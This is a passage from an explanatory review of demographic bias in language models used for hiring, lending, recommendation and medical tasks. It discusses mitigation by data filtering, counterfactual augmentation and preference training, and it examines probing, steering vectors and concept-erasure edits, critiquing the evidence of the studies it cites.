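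The 0.94 correlation comes from the study's four main models, which had already been through post-training. Sivakumar and colleagues also compared Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B before and after post-training, and found correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. Post-training reduced the average bias only a little, from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon. On a separate question-answering test, the correlation between results before and after prompting was at least 0.98 for age, but was as low as 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. A correlation isn't affected by a shift that applies equally to all occupations, so these figures are compatible with the overall shift towards women that Gadhia and colleagues observed.

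Prompts meant to reduce bias had mixed results. Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 27.8% with an ordinary prompt and 25.8% when told to avoid bias. Asking it to review its own answer for stereotypes slightly increased the bias. Replacing the gendered words with neutral placeholders and asking the question again cut the bias to about 6% and the correlation to 0.69, but the correlation stayed above 0.9 in Mistral and Falcon. Telling the model that, for example, all flutists are men and all drummers are women partly reversed the bias in Llama 3 instead of removing it, with correlations of −0.62 in the 8B model and −0.80 in the 70B model. In Falcon, the correlation was still 0.87.

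### Changing the training data

The most common way to reduce biased associations in training text is to filter out offensive documents. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they found. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also made the vulnerable groups they should protect more underrepresented. One reason may be that filters often rely on words and style. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the block list for C4, a widely used collection of web text, removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language.

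Filtering also has unpredictable effects on bias. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the stereotype score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Leaving out Reddit brought gender bias closer to neutral on two tests, but the results for race moved in opposite directions on the same tests. Scores varied even among ten models that differed only in their random starting point, by 3.9 points overall and by 19.4 for physical appearance, so a developer that trains one model on filtered data and sees a small improvement can't be sure the filter caused it.

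Counterfactual data augmentation is more targeted. For each sentence that mentions gender, the developer adds a copy with the gender swapped. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of pairing "the guy programmed at his computer" with "the woman programmed at her computer". In the nurse example, this would produce equal numbers of "she" and "he", so the best prediction would become 0.5 for each.

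*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this by pretraining very small models. The swapped sentences made the training text about 59% larger. They slowed the learning of some linguistic concepts at first, but with longer training the model nearly caught up, and its bias stopped growing. A control run added the same number of random duplicate sentences instead. These slowed learning just as much but barely reduced bias, so repetition caused the slowdown and balancing the text reduced the bias. The result may not carry over to a model thousands of times larger, for which 59% more text would be very expensive.

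Developers can use the same method with less computation in fine-tuning. But Parihar, Parde and Liu (2026) point out in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* that swapping words mechanically can produce unrealistic sentences that ignore social context, and that training on them can harm the model's language ability. They add context to the swapped sentences and discard those the model rates as implausible. This reduced bias on tests of gender bias without the usual loss of language ability.

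### Fine-tuning, preference training and overcorrection

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of retraining a finished model. One test asked questions with no good answer, such as whether a jogger or a wheelchair user is more productive. Before retraining, Llama-3.1-8B avoided the stereotype in 52.4% of its replies. Fine-tuning on counter-stereotyped answers barely changed that share (52.1%), and DPO raised it to 58.6%. A method that trained the model to be both helpful and harmless lowered it to 46.1%, perhaps because a model trained to be helpful is less likely to say that it can't tell.

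The task vector method did best, raising the score to 82.8%. It trains a copy of the model to give biased answers, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. However, it also cut accuracy by 22.6 points on a reading test and by 34 points on a test of everyday reasoning. The unmodified model also scored 82.8% when asked to think step by step and avoid bias.

That result makes prompting look better than it did in Sivakumar and colleagues' study, but the tasks differ. A prompt can easily get a model to reply that it doesn't know who is more productive, but a hiring screener has to answer yes or no. The score also has a serious flaw, because replies that pick the wheelchair user count as unbiased, so a model that always reversed the stereotype would score 100%.

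Vo and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the arbitrary preferences they studied more than prompting did. After they trained Olmo-3-7B on 60 requests, each with many different valid answers, deep biases fell from 10.8% to 6.3% of requests in the full set, and shallow biases fell from 25.0% to 14.7%. The best system prompt found by an automatic search reduced them only to 9.2% and 19.2%. Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones, but their figures support this only for prompting, which removed 15% of the deep biases and 23% of the shallow ones. Fine-tuning removed just over 40% of each.

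Preference training can easily overcorrect a bias. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) tracked a stereotype score, on which 50 is neutral, while training Llama 3 8B with different methods. Supervised fine-tuning on equal numbers of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped examples rarely pushed the score below 50, because the best prediction for balanced data is one half, as in the balanced nurse sentences. With DPO, the score kept falling as training went on, so the bias would reverse unless the developer stopped at the right moment. This happens because DPO rewards the model for widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and the preference pairs contain no information about when the two should be equally likely.

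Something similar may have happened in commercial post-training, which would account for the preferences for women and Black candidates that Gao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured. The overcorrection is uneven, though. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that most models scored non-White candidates higher than White ones when a job advertisement used inclusive language. The largest gap was 2.03 points, for Gemma 3. When the advertisement stressed cultural fit, Mistral scored non-White candidates 1.27 points lower.

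The overcorrection seems not to have extended to disabled candidates at all. Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in the safety portion of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and found that examples advocating equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than those advocating gender equality and 40% rarer than those advocating racial equality. The evidence is only suggestive because it covers three groups and one model's data, but a developer could test the explanation directly by adding more examples about disability and repeating the audit.

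Most of these remedies require access to the weights. A deployer that rents its model can still choose a different one. The gaps in Gao and colleagues' table vary enough between models to make switching worthwhile, provided the deployer compares the models using its own prompt.

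## How models represent race and gender internally

A model that shows no gap in a paired audit may have no association between the group and the decision, or it may have one that doesn't affect its answer. The outputs look the same in both cases, but the activations may differ. Researchers can search the activations for a pattern that varies with race or gender, then change that pattern to see whether the decision changes.

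### Finding a demographic direction

The usual method starts with matched files like those in a paired audit. The researcher runs each pair through the model and records the activation at one layer, normally at the last word of the prompt, where the model has combined information from everything before it. Subtracting one activation from the other leaves only what the name changed. Averaging the differences over all N pairs gives

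μ = (1/N) Σ (h_B − h_W)

where h_B and h_W are the activations for the same file with a Black name and with a White name.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers (real ones have thousands), and three pairs of names gave differences of (0.2, 1.1), (−0.3, 0.9) and (0.1, 1.0). The average difference is (0, 1). The differences in the first number average to zero, while those in the second are all close to 1, so the demographic direction runs along the second number.

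Averaging produces a vector even from noise, so the researcher has to check it. One way is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the group from some of the activations, and test it on the rest. Another, called steering, is to add the vector to the activations while the model runs and see how the output changes.

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses this hypothesis to explain why moving activations along a direction should change behaviour predictably. The hypothesis may not hold for every concept, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) acknowledges that nobody knows precisely why steering works.

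### Information that is present and information the model uses

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about an applicant's race or gender. This is a weak finding when the prompt includes the applicant's name, because the model could hardly process the name without leaving some trace of it. The model uses the information only if changing it would change the output. A model might use an applicant's name to address a letter correctly but not to assess the loan.

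Even a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing it with a floor, which is what simple features of the text already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. The useful figure is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe identifies applicants' gender correctly 95% of the time, and a program that only counts words manages 94%. The probe has closed only a sixth of the gap between word counting and perfect accuracy, so its high score is weak evidence about how the model represents gender. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model uses gender, because showing that requires an intervention such as steering.

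### Equal approvals, different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, applied these methods to mortgage decisions. They created 1,500 pairs of applications, each listing a name, credit score, income, loan amount, county and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). Only the name differed within a pair, and it came from a list of 15 typically White or 15 typically Black names. The main model was the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers. It could answer only "A" for approve or "B" for deny.

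The model approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one, which is easily explained by chance (p = 0.83 on McNemar's test). The model approved more applicants as credit scores rose, so it was responding to the finances. It was also equally confident in its decisions for both groups, and a lending audit based on outputs alone would pass it.

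The distance between the two groups' mean activations grew from close to 0 in the model's first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal, learns not to use it, and finally shrinks it as a kind of fail-safe.

The raw distances exaggerate this pattern. The distance was about 1% of the size of the activations both at layer 24, where it started to grow, and at layer 46, near its peak, so much of the growth comes from the activations getting larger overall. The drop at the end is also ambiguous. Models of this type rescale their activations just before producing an answer, which would shrink the distance even if the model suppressed nothing. The activations within each pair pointed in almost the same direction throughout but became slightly less aligned in the last layer, which would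 be odd if the model were merging the groups there.

### What steering did to the decisions

To find out whether the difference mattered, Tripathy and Buckmann added it to the activations at one layer at a time:

h̃ = h + d · α · μ

Here h is the original activation and h̃ the steered one. Setting d to +1 pushes towards the average for Black names, and −1 pushes towards the average for White names. The multiplier α sets the strength, from 0 to 40. In a random sample of 100 pairs, the model had originally approved 32 applicants with White names and 31 with Black names. There were four conditions:

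| Original decision | Name | Push towards | Flip tested | Result in Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | White | Black average | Approve to deny | Almost all flipped in layers 18 to 24 at α = 40 |
| Approved | Black | White average | Approve to deny | Far fewer flips |
| Denied | White | Black average | Deny to approve | No significant flipping |
| Denied | Black | White average | Deny to approve | No significant flipping |

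Only the push towards the Black average had much effect, and it produced denials. If the model treated the two directions alike, the first two rows would match, and so would the last two. Comparing the first two rows is most informative because both start with approved applicants who have similar finances. The paper also compares the first row with the last, which is less fair. Denied applicants may be much further from the threshold than approved ones, so the same push could have less effect on them.

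The asymmetry varies by model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B also approved both groups about equally and showed a growing distance between them. But steering worked best on applicants with Black names, and it worked in the later layers instead of the middle ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that a hidden association has the same direction or location in every model.

In Gemma, steering in the later layers had little effect, although the distance between the groups was greatest there. That difference might have been noise, or the model might already have used the information. To test this, Tripathy and Buckmann took the vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 and added them at layer 24, where steering still affected decisions. The vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals at α = 10. The vectors from layers 44 and 46 both flipped a larger share than layer 24's own vector at the same multiplier.

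They take this as proof that the late difference is a real and amplified racial signal. However, the formula doesn't put the vectors on a common scale. The layer-46 vector has a length of about 1,200, so multiplying it by 10 gives a push of about 12,000. A push that large might flip decisions almost regardless of what the vector represents.

The researchers had less success working out what the vector consists of. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split an activation into many features. Only a few features are active at once, and the hope is that each will have a meaning a person can recognise. At layers 12, 24, 31 and 41, they ranked the features by how closely they tracked the applicant's race after controlling for financial details and county. None of the top features had an obvious racial meaning. The signal may be spread across many features, or the autoencoders,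 with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to isolate it. An auditor who finds no "race" feature therefore can't conclude that the model ignores race.

### Do the flips show a live bias?

One objection to the steering results is that steering puts the model in states it never reaches in use. At layer 24, changing the names shifts the activations along this direction by about 1% of their size on average, while steering at α = 40 shifts them by about 40%. A decision that flips under steering this strong does not necessarily depend on race when the shift is only as large as names produce. The paired audit tested shifts of that ordinary size, and 22 of 1,500 decisions changed, almost evenly in both directions.

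Extreme steering can also break a model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the third model in the study, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below one half at the layers where steering had an effect, so the model was no longer reliably attempting the task. Tripathy and Buckmann sensibly don't count this as evidence for or against bias. But a steered model could still answer "A" or "B" while in an abnormal state.

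They also ran placebo tests to check whether any change of name would produce the same results, repeating the procedure with pairs in which both names were typically White or both typically Black. The resulting vectors were much shorter and flipped far fewer approvals. So the original vector reflects something that differs between the two lists of names, whether race itself or something correlated with it, such as social class.

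The placebo vectors were shorter than the Black–White one, so multiplying them by 40 gave a smaller push and doesn't settle the objection about strength. A better control would be a random vector of the same length as the Black–White one, which the paper doesn't report. If random pushes of that size also turned approvals into denials, the flips would be weak evidence about race. The second condition in the table is some evidence against this, since an equally long push in the opposite direction left most approvals intact. It isn't conclusive, because a model can tolerate a push in one direction and fail when pushed in the other.

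The flips therefore show that the model's decisions can depend on this direction, but they don't show whether the decisions depend on it in ordinary use. Tripathy and Buckmann also made a racial gap reappear in Gemma's decisions, which is better evidence that its equal approval rates were fragile.

Steering within a model's normal range avoids much of the problem. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) first remove an input's existing signal along the direction, then add back a controlled amount, λ. They scale λ so that −1 to 1 covers the range the model showed on a separate set of texts. The audit measures how much the output changes per unit of λ.

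In one test by Cyberey and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B rated the credit risk of 1,000 applicants. Changing the stated gender from male to female lowered the predicted chance of bad credit by only 0.7 percentage points, but each unit of steering towards the feminine end lowered it by 5.1 points. To check this against ordinary inputs, they replaced the stated gender with first names. The predicted chance was 4.3 points lower for names that almost only women have than for names that almost only men have. So the model did use gender, but the simplest paired audit, which changes only the stated gender, revealed little of this.

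But the agreement depends on very strongly gendered names. When the test included all names that were at least 90% male or female, the gap fell to 1.3 points, so the steering result is closer to a worst case than to what a typical applicant would experience. Steering isolated gender well. It changed the share of the variation in ratings due to other factors, such as credit history, by at most 0.01, while adding names changed it by up to 0.07. On tasks about university admissions and medical questions, both steering and the ordinary audit found little bias.

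The results for race are less stable. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, decided whether to convict defendants based on a short quotation. Steering towards the Black end of one race vector raised the conviction rate by 19.7 points per unit, but doing the same with a vector derived from different texts raised it by only 4.6. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the conviction rate was 14.7 points lower for Black defendants than for White ones. A model may respond quite differently to an explicit label than to the associations a vector captures, so auditors need to state which they tested.

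### Race in credit decisions, layer by layer

Cook and Kazinnik (2025) report both output gaps and internal signals in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*. They gave five open models the details of 197 simulated mortgage applicants, changed only the stated race, and asked what interest rate to offer. Every model offered Black applicants higher rates on average, by between 5 and 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Four of the five gaps were larger than the 6.5 basis points that earlier research found in human lending after accounting for similar financial details.

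To trace race inside the models, they wrote pairs of sentences such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence with "white" in place of "Black". They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences in activations varied most, rather than averaging the differences. They then mapped how strongly each part of Mistral v0.3, a small model with 32 layers, responded to that direction. When the model had to approve or reject a loan, the response was mostly in the last few layers. When it had to set an interest rate, very early layers also responded strongly.

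Cook and Kazinnik suggest that race therefore plays a more basic part in setting rates. The map can't establish this because it shows only where the information is present. In Gemma, for example, the racial difference was largest in layers where steering had almost no effect.

The same information can also push decisions in opposite directions. When Mistral was given only a credit score and the applicant's race, it charged low-scoring Black applicants more than low-scoring White applicants, but was also more confident about approving them. It charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than White applicants when told it was a White loan officer, and 37 basis points less when told it was a Black loan officer. A lender therefore can't tell from a race vector alone which group a model will favour.

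The models still picked up a signal of race when Cook and Kazinnik replaced the applicant's stated race with a college. The college was either Howard University, a historically Black institution, or Brigham Young University (BYU), where under 1% of students identify as Black. Mistral's race direction responded sharply at the college's name and hardly at all elsewhere in the sentence. When given full financial details, all five models charged the Howard applicant more on average, by 1 to 16 basis points. Some of this gap could reflect religion rather than race, since nearly all BYU students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

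Adjusting the activations along the race vector reduced the gaps by about a third on average, which is the best evidence that the models used race. But a model that registers race less isn't necessarily fairer. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that Llama 3 70B's explicit bias score fell from 49.6% to 8.1% after post-training, but its implicit bias rose, and it became more likely to associate "black" with guilt and weapons. The paper's explanation is that the post-trained model treated "black" and "white" as colours when they could mean either colours or races. If so, the model may have failed to apply what it had learned about avoiding racial bias because it didn't register that race was involved.

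### What models infer about their users

Models may also represent the person they are talking to. In the warehouse company's screener, that is the recruiter, but in a loan chatbot it would be the applicant. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. They described the results as evidence of an internal "user model" and built a dashboard that displayed it to users.

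The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but Garg later found that a classifier given only the text of the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the user's attributes, so almost any method could have identified those attributes. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy does not show whether the model has an internal model of the user.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) avoided part of this problem by training probes only on introductions in which users either stated an attribute, such as their race, or gave no such information. It then applied the probes to conversations about foods, hobbies and other topics that people associate with particular groups. After six exchanges on stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma 2 9B labelled the user Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when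 the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. But probes can be unreliable in long conversations. The probes for both models tended to label users as children even when the topics were neutral and nobody had mentioned age.

Asking a model directly would not have revealed this. When users asked questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect requests revealed more. When asked for a story about a festival from the user's culture, Llama described Korean street food and K-pop, although the user had never mentioned their background.

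The stereotype sometimes outweighed what the user had said. When users stated their gender and then discussed topics associated with a different one, Llama's probe gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. Gemma also mentioned the stereotyped gender in an additional 7.8% to 26.3% of its answers to indirect questions, depending on the genders involved. The change in Gemma's answers is better evidence that a model uses what it infers, because it affects the text the user receives.

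Newer tools can read such inferences without a separate probe for each attribute. *Predictive Concept Decoders* describes a system that compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts and answers questions about them in plain language, including questions about the user. Its answers need the same comparison with the conversation's text that Garg made for the earlier probes.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the inferences by steering. When users had stated their group, steering towards it made it the model's most probable answer in more than 77% of conversations. When the steering was too strong, the replies broke down until they contained only the group's name. When users had said nothing about themselves, they steered towards "no information" instead, but the models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions.

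## Editing demographic information out of a model's activations

Engineers with access to a model's weights can use a demographic direction both to look for a bias and to remove it. How well removal works depends on how they edit the activations.

### Three ways to edit an activation

Let u be a demographic direction scaled to length 1, and let h be an activation. The dot product h·u measures how far h extends along u, which we call the position of h. Suppose the average position is 3 for one group's activations and 1 for the other's, so the midpoint, b, is 2. Suppose also that an applicant's activation has position 2.8.

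| Operation | Formula | Applicant's new position | New group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector (here a = −1) | h + a·u | 1.8 | 2 and 0 |
| Deleting the component along u | h − (h·u)u | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Moving the component to the midpoint | h − (h·u − b)u | 2 | 2 and 2 |

All three operations change only the activation's component along u. If the applicant's full activation is (2.8, 5) and u points along the first coordinate, the midpoint edit produces (2, 5), leaving the 5, which might reflect work experience, unchanged.

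Steering, which Tripathy and Buckmann used to flip mortgage decisions, adds a vector to the activations. It moves everyone by the same amount, so the groups remain 2 apart. To bring them together, the software would have to shift only one group, and would need to know who belongs to it. *Representation Surgery* (2024) shows that the shift that disturbs the activations least is the difference between the group averages, here −2 for the first group. Engineers often have to find the right strength by trial and error. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), for example, tries a range of strengths and measures bias and accuracy at each one.

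Deletion treats both groups alike, but it moves everyone to 0, where neither group's activations normally lie, and later layers may not work properly on such unfamiliar input. The midpoint edit, also called affine concept editing, makes the groups equal too, but keeps activations in their usual range. It doesn't require a demographic label for the applicant and has no strength setting to tune.

### Why the group averages matter

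Researchers call the removal of an attribute from activations concept erasure. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", proves when erasure succeeds against linear classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum of its numbers. A linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all the groups have the same average activation. The "if" part holds because the score is a weighted sum, so a group's average score is the score of its average activation. Groups with equal average activations therefore have equal average scores, and the classifier gains nothing by using the activations.

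Many edits meet this condition. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

Here m is the average of all the activations. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the group, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that with two groups, the edit removes at most one direction. LEACE moves everyone to the overall average, which isn't always the midpoint. If three quarters of the applicants in the example came from the first group, the target would be 2.5.

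The researcher's labels may not match the concept the model has learned, since names that signal race may also signal social class. EleutherAI, a research group that helped develop LEACE, argues that the difference between group averages is then the safest direction to use, because no other direction has a better worst case. If the model's concept is linear and predicts the labels better than a constant guess, moving the activations along this difference is certain to shift the concept the intended way.

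### Closing the gaps in a résumé screener

Karvonen and Marks applied the midpoint edit to four open models that were screening résumés. They computed race and gender directions from short synthetic scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, so the edit had to work on a different kind of text. At each layer, they averaged each group's activations over all the words in the prompt and subtracted one average from the other. They then divided each number in the resulting vector by its standard deviation and scaled the vector to length 1. As each model processed a résumé, the edit moved its activations to the midpoint along both directions at every word and layer.

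Dividing by the standard deviation reduced the damage to Google's Gemma-3 models. It also means the direction no longer lines up with the difference between the two groups' averages. By the published formula, the edit therefore doesn't make those averages exactly equal, so it evidently worked without completely erasing the demographic information.

The test used 111 real résumés from information technology. With realistic company details in the prompt, the unedited models favoured Black candidates by up to 11 points. After the edit, race and gender gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. Every prompt also contained an anti-bias instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how the edit performs without one.

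The edit also worked on anonymised résumés in which only a college hinted at race. Karvonen and Marks added a line about an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and editing the activations along the race direction from the synthetic scenarios removed most of that preference. An employer that only blanked out names would have missed this bias. The edit's success suggests that the models were reacting to race rather than to prestige or region, although Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they can't fully separate these.

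To check for side effects, they gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and compared the share of candidates who got interviews under the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
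| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

MMLU scores fell by 0.10 to 3.71 points. Plain deletion worked in Mistral and Gemma-2 but broke the Gemma-3 models, possibly because their activations are unusually large.

Correcting bias can't fully explain why Gemma-3 12B's interview rate rose, although the paper attributes the changes in interview rates mainly to that. If a model closes a 12-point gap by raising one group to the other's rate, the overall rate rises by 6 points, but here it rose by 13.5. The edit must have made the model more lenient in general. With simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points. An employer that adopts the edit should check how many people the screener now passes, as well as who they are.

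### A weaker result in smaller models

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with a similar idea in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They had Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B make university admissions and hiring decisions about invented applicants whose names suggested one of four racial groups.

The researchers used a trained subspace, a set of many directions, to represent race, instead of averaging differences. To train it, they copied the part of one applicant's activation that lay in the subspace into another applicant's activation, and adjusted the subspace until the model decided as if the second applicant had the first one's name. In Gemma, the best subspace for admissions had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions and achieved this in 85% of test cases. The researchers then replaced each applicant's values in the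 subspace with the average across races, at one layer and only at the last word of the prompt.

This reduced Gemma's bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. Deleting the subspace reduced the score by 81% in admissions, but in hiring it made Gemma reject everyone. Deleting 500 random dimensions had the same effect. Llama's bias fell by 32% in admissions, but the method failed in hiring.

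The edit also did not transfer well to other prompts. A subspace trained on admissions reduced bias in hiring, but when Nguyen and Tan put the admissions profile into a bulleted list, averaging along the subspace cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the edit lowered the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the entire layer lowered it to 5.1, so little of the reduction can be attributed to the race subspace.

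The contrast with Karvonen and Marks is partly due to the measure. Nguyen and Tan's score counts every profile for which the four names lead to different decisions, while a gap in acceptance rates counts only the differences that remain after those in opposite directions cancel out. In the acceptance rates Nguyen and Tan report, the largest gap between any two races in hiring fell from 7.5 points to 1.5, which is about as good as Karvonen and Marks's result. In admissions, it fell from 12.25 points to 5.25 and switched from favouring White applicants over Black applicants to favouring Black applicants over White applicants.

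The location of the edit probably matters too. Changing only the last word at layer 10 leaves the applicant's name intact earlier in the prompt, where later layers can still use it. Karvonen and Marks avoided this by editing every word at every layer. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) gives the same weakness as the cause of 5 of the 47 outputs it examined, in which a steered Gemma-3 4B kept the bias. When asked to counter "Boys are careless", the model extended the insult to people of all genders.

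The size of the subspace is a likely cause of the poor transfer. A 500-dimensional subspace trained on one prompt template can pick up details of the wording, whereas a single direction averaged over many scenarios has less capacity to do so. Karvonen and Marks's models were also several times larger. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Steering features and a failed deletion

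Earlier attempts to reduce bias by adding vectors had mixed results. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The label described the text that activated the feature, which was a poor guide to the effect of increasing it.

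Two other features, for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives, lowered bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test with questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. At strength 5, the multiple-perspectives feature cut age bias by 17% but overall bias by only about 3%. In a small comparison on political topics, Anthropic found that prompts changed the answers about as precisely as features did.

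In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues used part of BBQ to compute a separate vector for each of eight attributes, such as age and race. The vectors improved results by 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second test and 1% on a third, so some of the benefit may be specific to BBQ's questions.

*Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest failure, in models that recommend films and books. The researchers gave each model the same viewing or reading history twice, once for a man and once for a woman, and measured how much the two lists of recommendations differed, from 0 for identical to 1 for entirely different. They then deleted the gender direction at the five layers most sensitive to gender. In Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the internal difference between the two versions shrank to about an eighth of its original size, but the difference between the film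 lists grew from 0.359 to 0.764. In the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between the lists grew from 0.400 to 0.499 for films and from 0.381 to 0.588 for books.

This doesn't refute Karvonen and Marks, because Lu and colleagues used deletion, the operation that broke Gemma-3. Their measure also rises if an edit makes a model's lists more erratic without favoring either gender. But an engineer who checked only the activations would have concluded that the edit worked.

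### What a linear edit leaves behind

Giving two groups the same average activation prevents only linear classifiers from telling them apart. Suppose one number in the activation is −1 for half of group A, 1 for the other half, and 0 for everyone in group B. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but checking whether the number is 0 separates them perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example in which a curved boundary still divides two groups after LEACE. A language model's layers are nonlinear, so the model could in principle use the remaining information.

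Equal overall averages can also hide differences among comparable people. If qualified applicants average 3 in group A and 1 in group B, unqualified applicants average the reverse, and half of each group is qualified, both groups average 2. *LEACE* guarantees only that the overall averages are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts this with a stricter condition that requires equality within each category of the task. The stricter condition is closer to what an employer needs, because equal treatment concerns applicants with the same qualifications.

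In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) developed a method meant to stop nonlinear classifiers, as well as linear ones, from detecting the erased attribute. They found that the activations became less useful for other tasks as more of the attribute was removed, though the loss was smaller for more capable models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) adds that earlier nonlinear methods give only limited guarantees of complete removal.

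An employer doesn't need to remove all the demographic information if the decisions come out equal. Karvonen and Marks's edit leaves even some linear traces of it, yet the gaps fell below 2.5 points. The model might start to use those traces when the prompt or the task changes, which is a reason to repeat the paired audit after each change.

Directions computed from two groups don't cover other groups. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White candidates, and only men and women. Even within these groups, separate edits for race and gender can miss a combination of the two. For example, a model's activations could encode a number that is 1 for Black women and White men, and 0 for Black men and White women. If all four groups are the same size, this number averages 0.5 for each race and each gender, so neither edit removes it. Engineers can fix this by treating each combination as its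 own group, but the averages of k groups can differ along up to k − 1 directions, so four combinations could require editing up to three. Adding age or disability would multiply the groups and leave fewer examples of each.

Wang and colleagues found that post-training shifts a model's internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and its representations of being Black or female towards higher odds. An edit for only race and gender could therefore remove those two advantages and leave the disadvantage for disabled candidates in place.

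### When a model needs the information

Some tasks, such as reviewing an employer's records for discrimination, require a model to use information about who belongs to which group. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research has focused too much on ignoring group differences, and *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) warns that forcing models to treat groups identically can cause serious factual errors.

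The conflict between removing bias and keeping useful information is greatest in medicine. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a feature in Gemma-2 2B that responded to the words "African American" in hospital notes. It also responded to gestational hypertension, which is more common among Black patients, and to cocaine use and incarceration. Deleting the feature would remove a medically relevant association along with the stigmatising ones.

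In a simple task where the model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and deleting its race feature reduced it to 46%. But on more realistic tasks, such as assessing a patient's risk from notes, deleting all the race features Ahsan and Wallace could identify changed the models' preference for "yes" or "no" by less than 3%. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the racial difference in four of five tasks, though it overcorrected in the cocaine task. The researchers suspect that in complex notes the models' representation of race is spread out and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, a stronger edit might also damage the models' medical reasoning.

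*Aligned but Blind* found that implicit bias rose after post-training, which is another reason to be wary of making a model less aware of race. The model linked "black" rather than "white" with negative words 64.1% of the time before post-training and 91.4% afterwards. An unbiased model would score about 50%. When the prompts included racial names, which made it clear that race was involved, the post-trained model's score fell to 38.5%.

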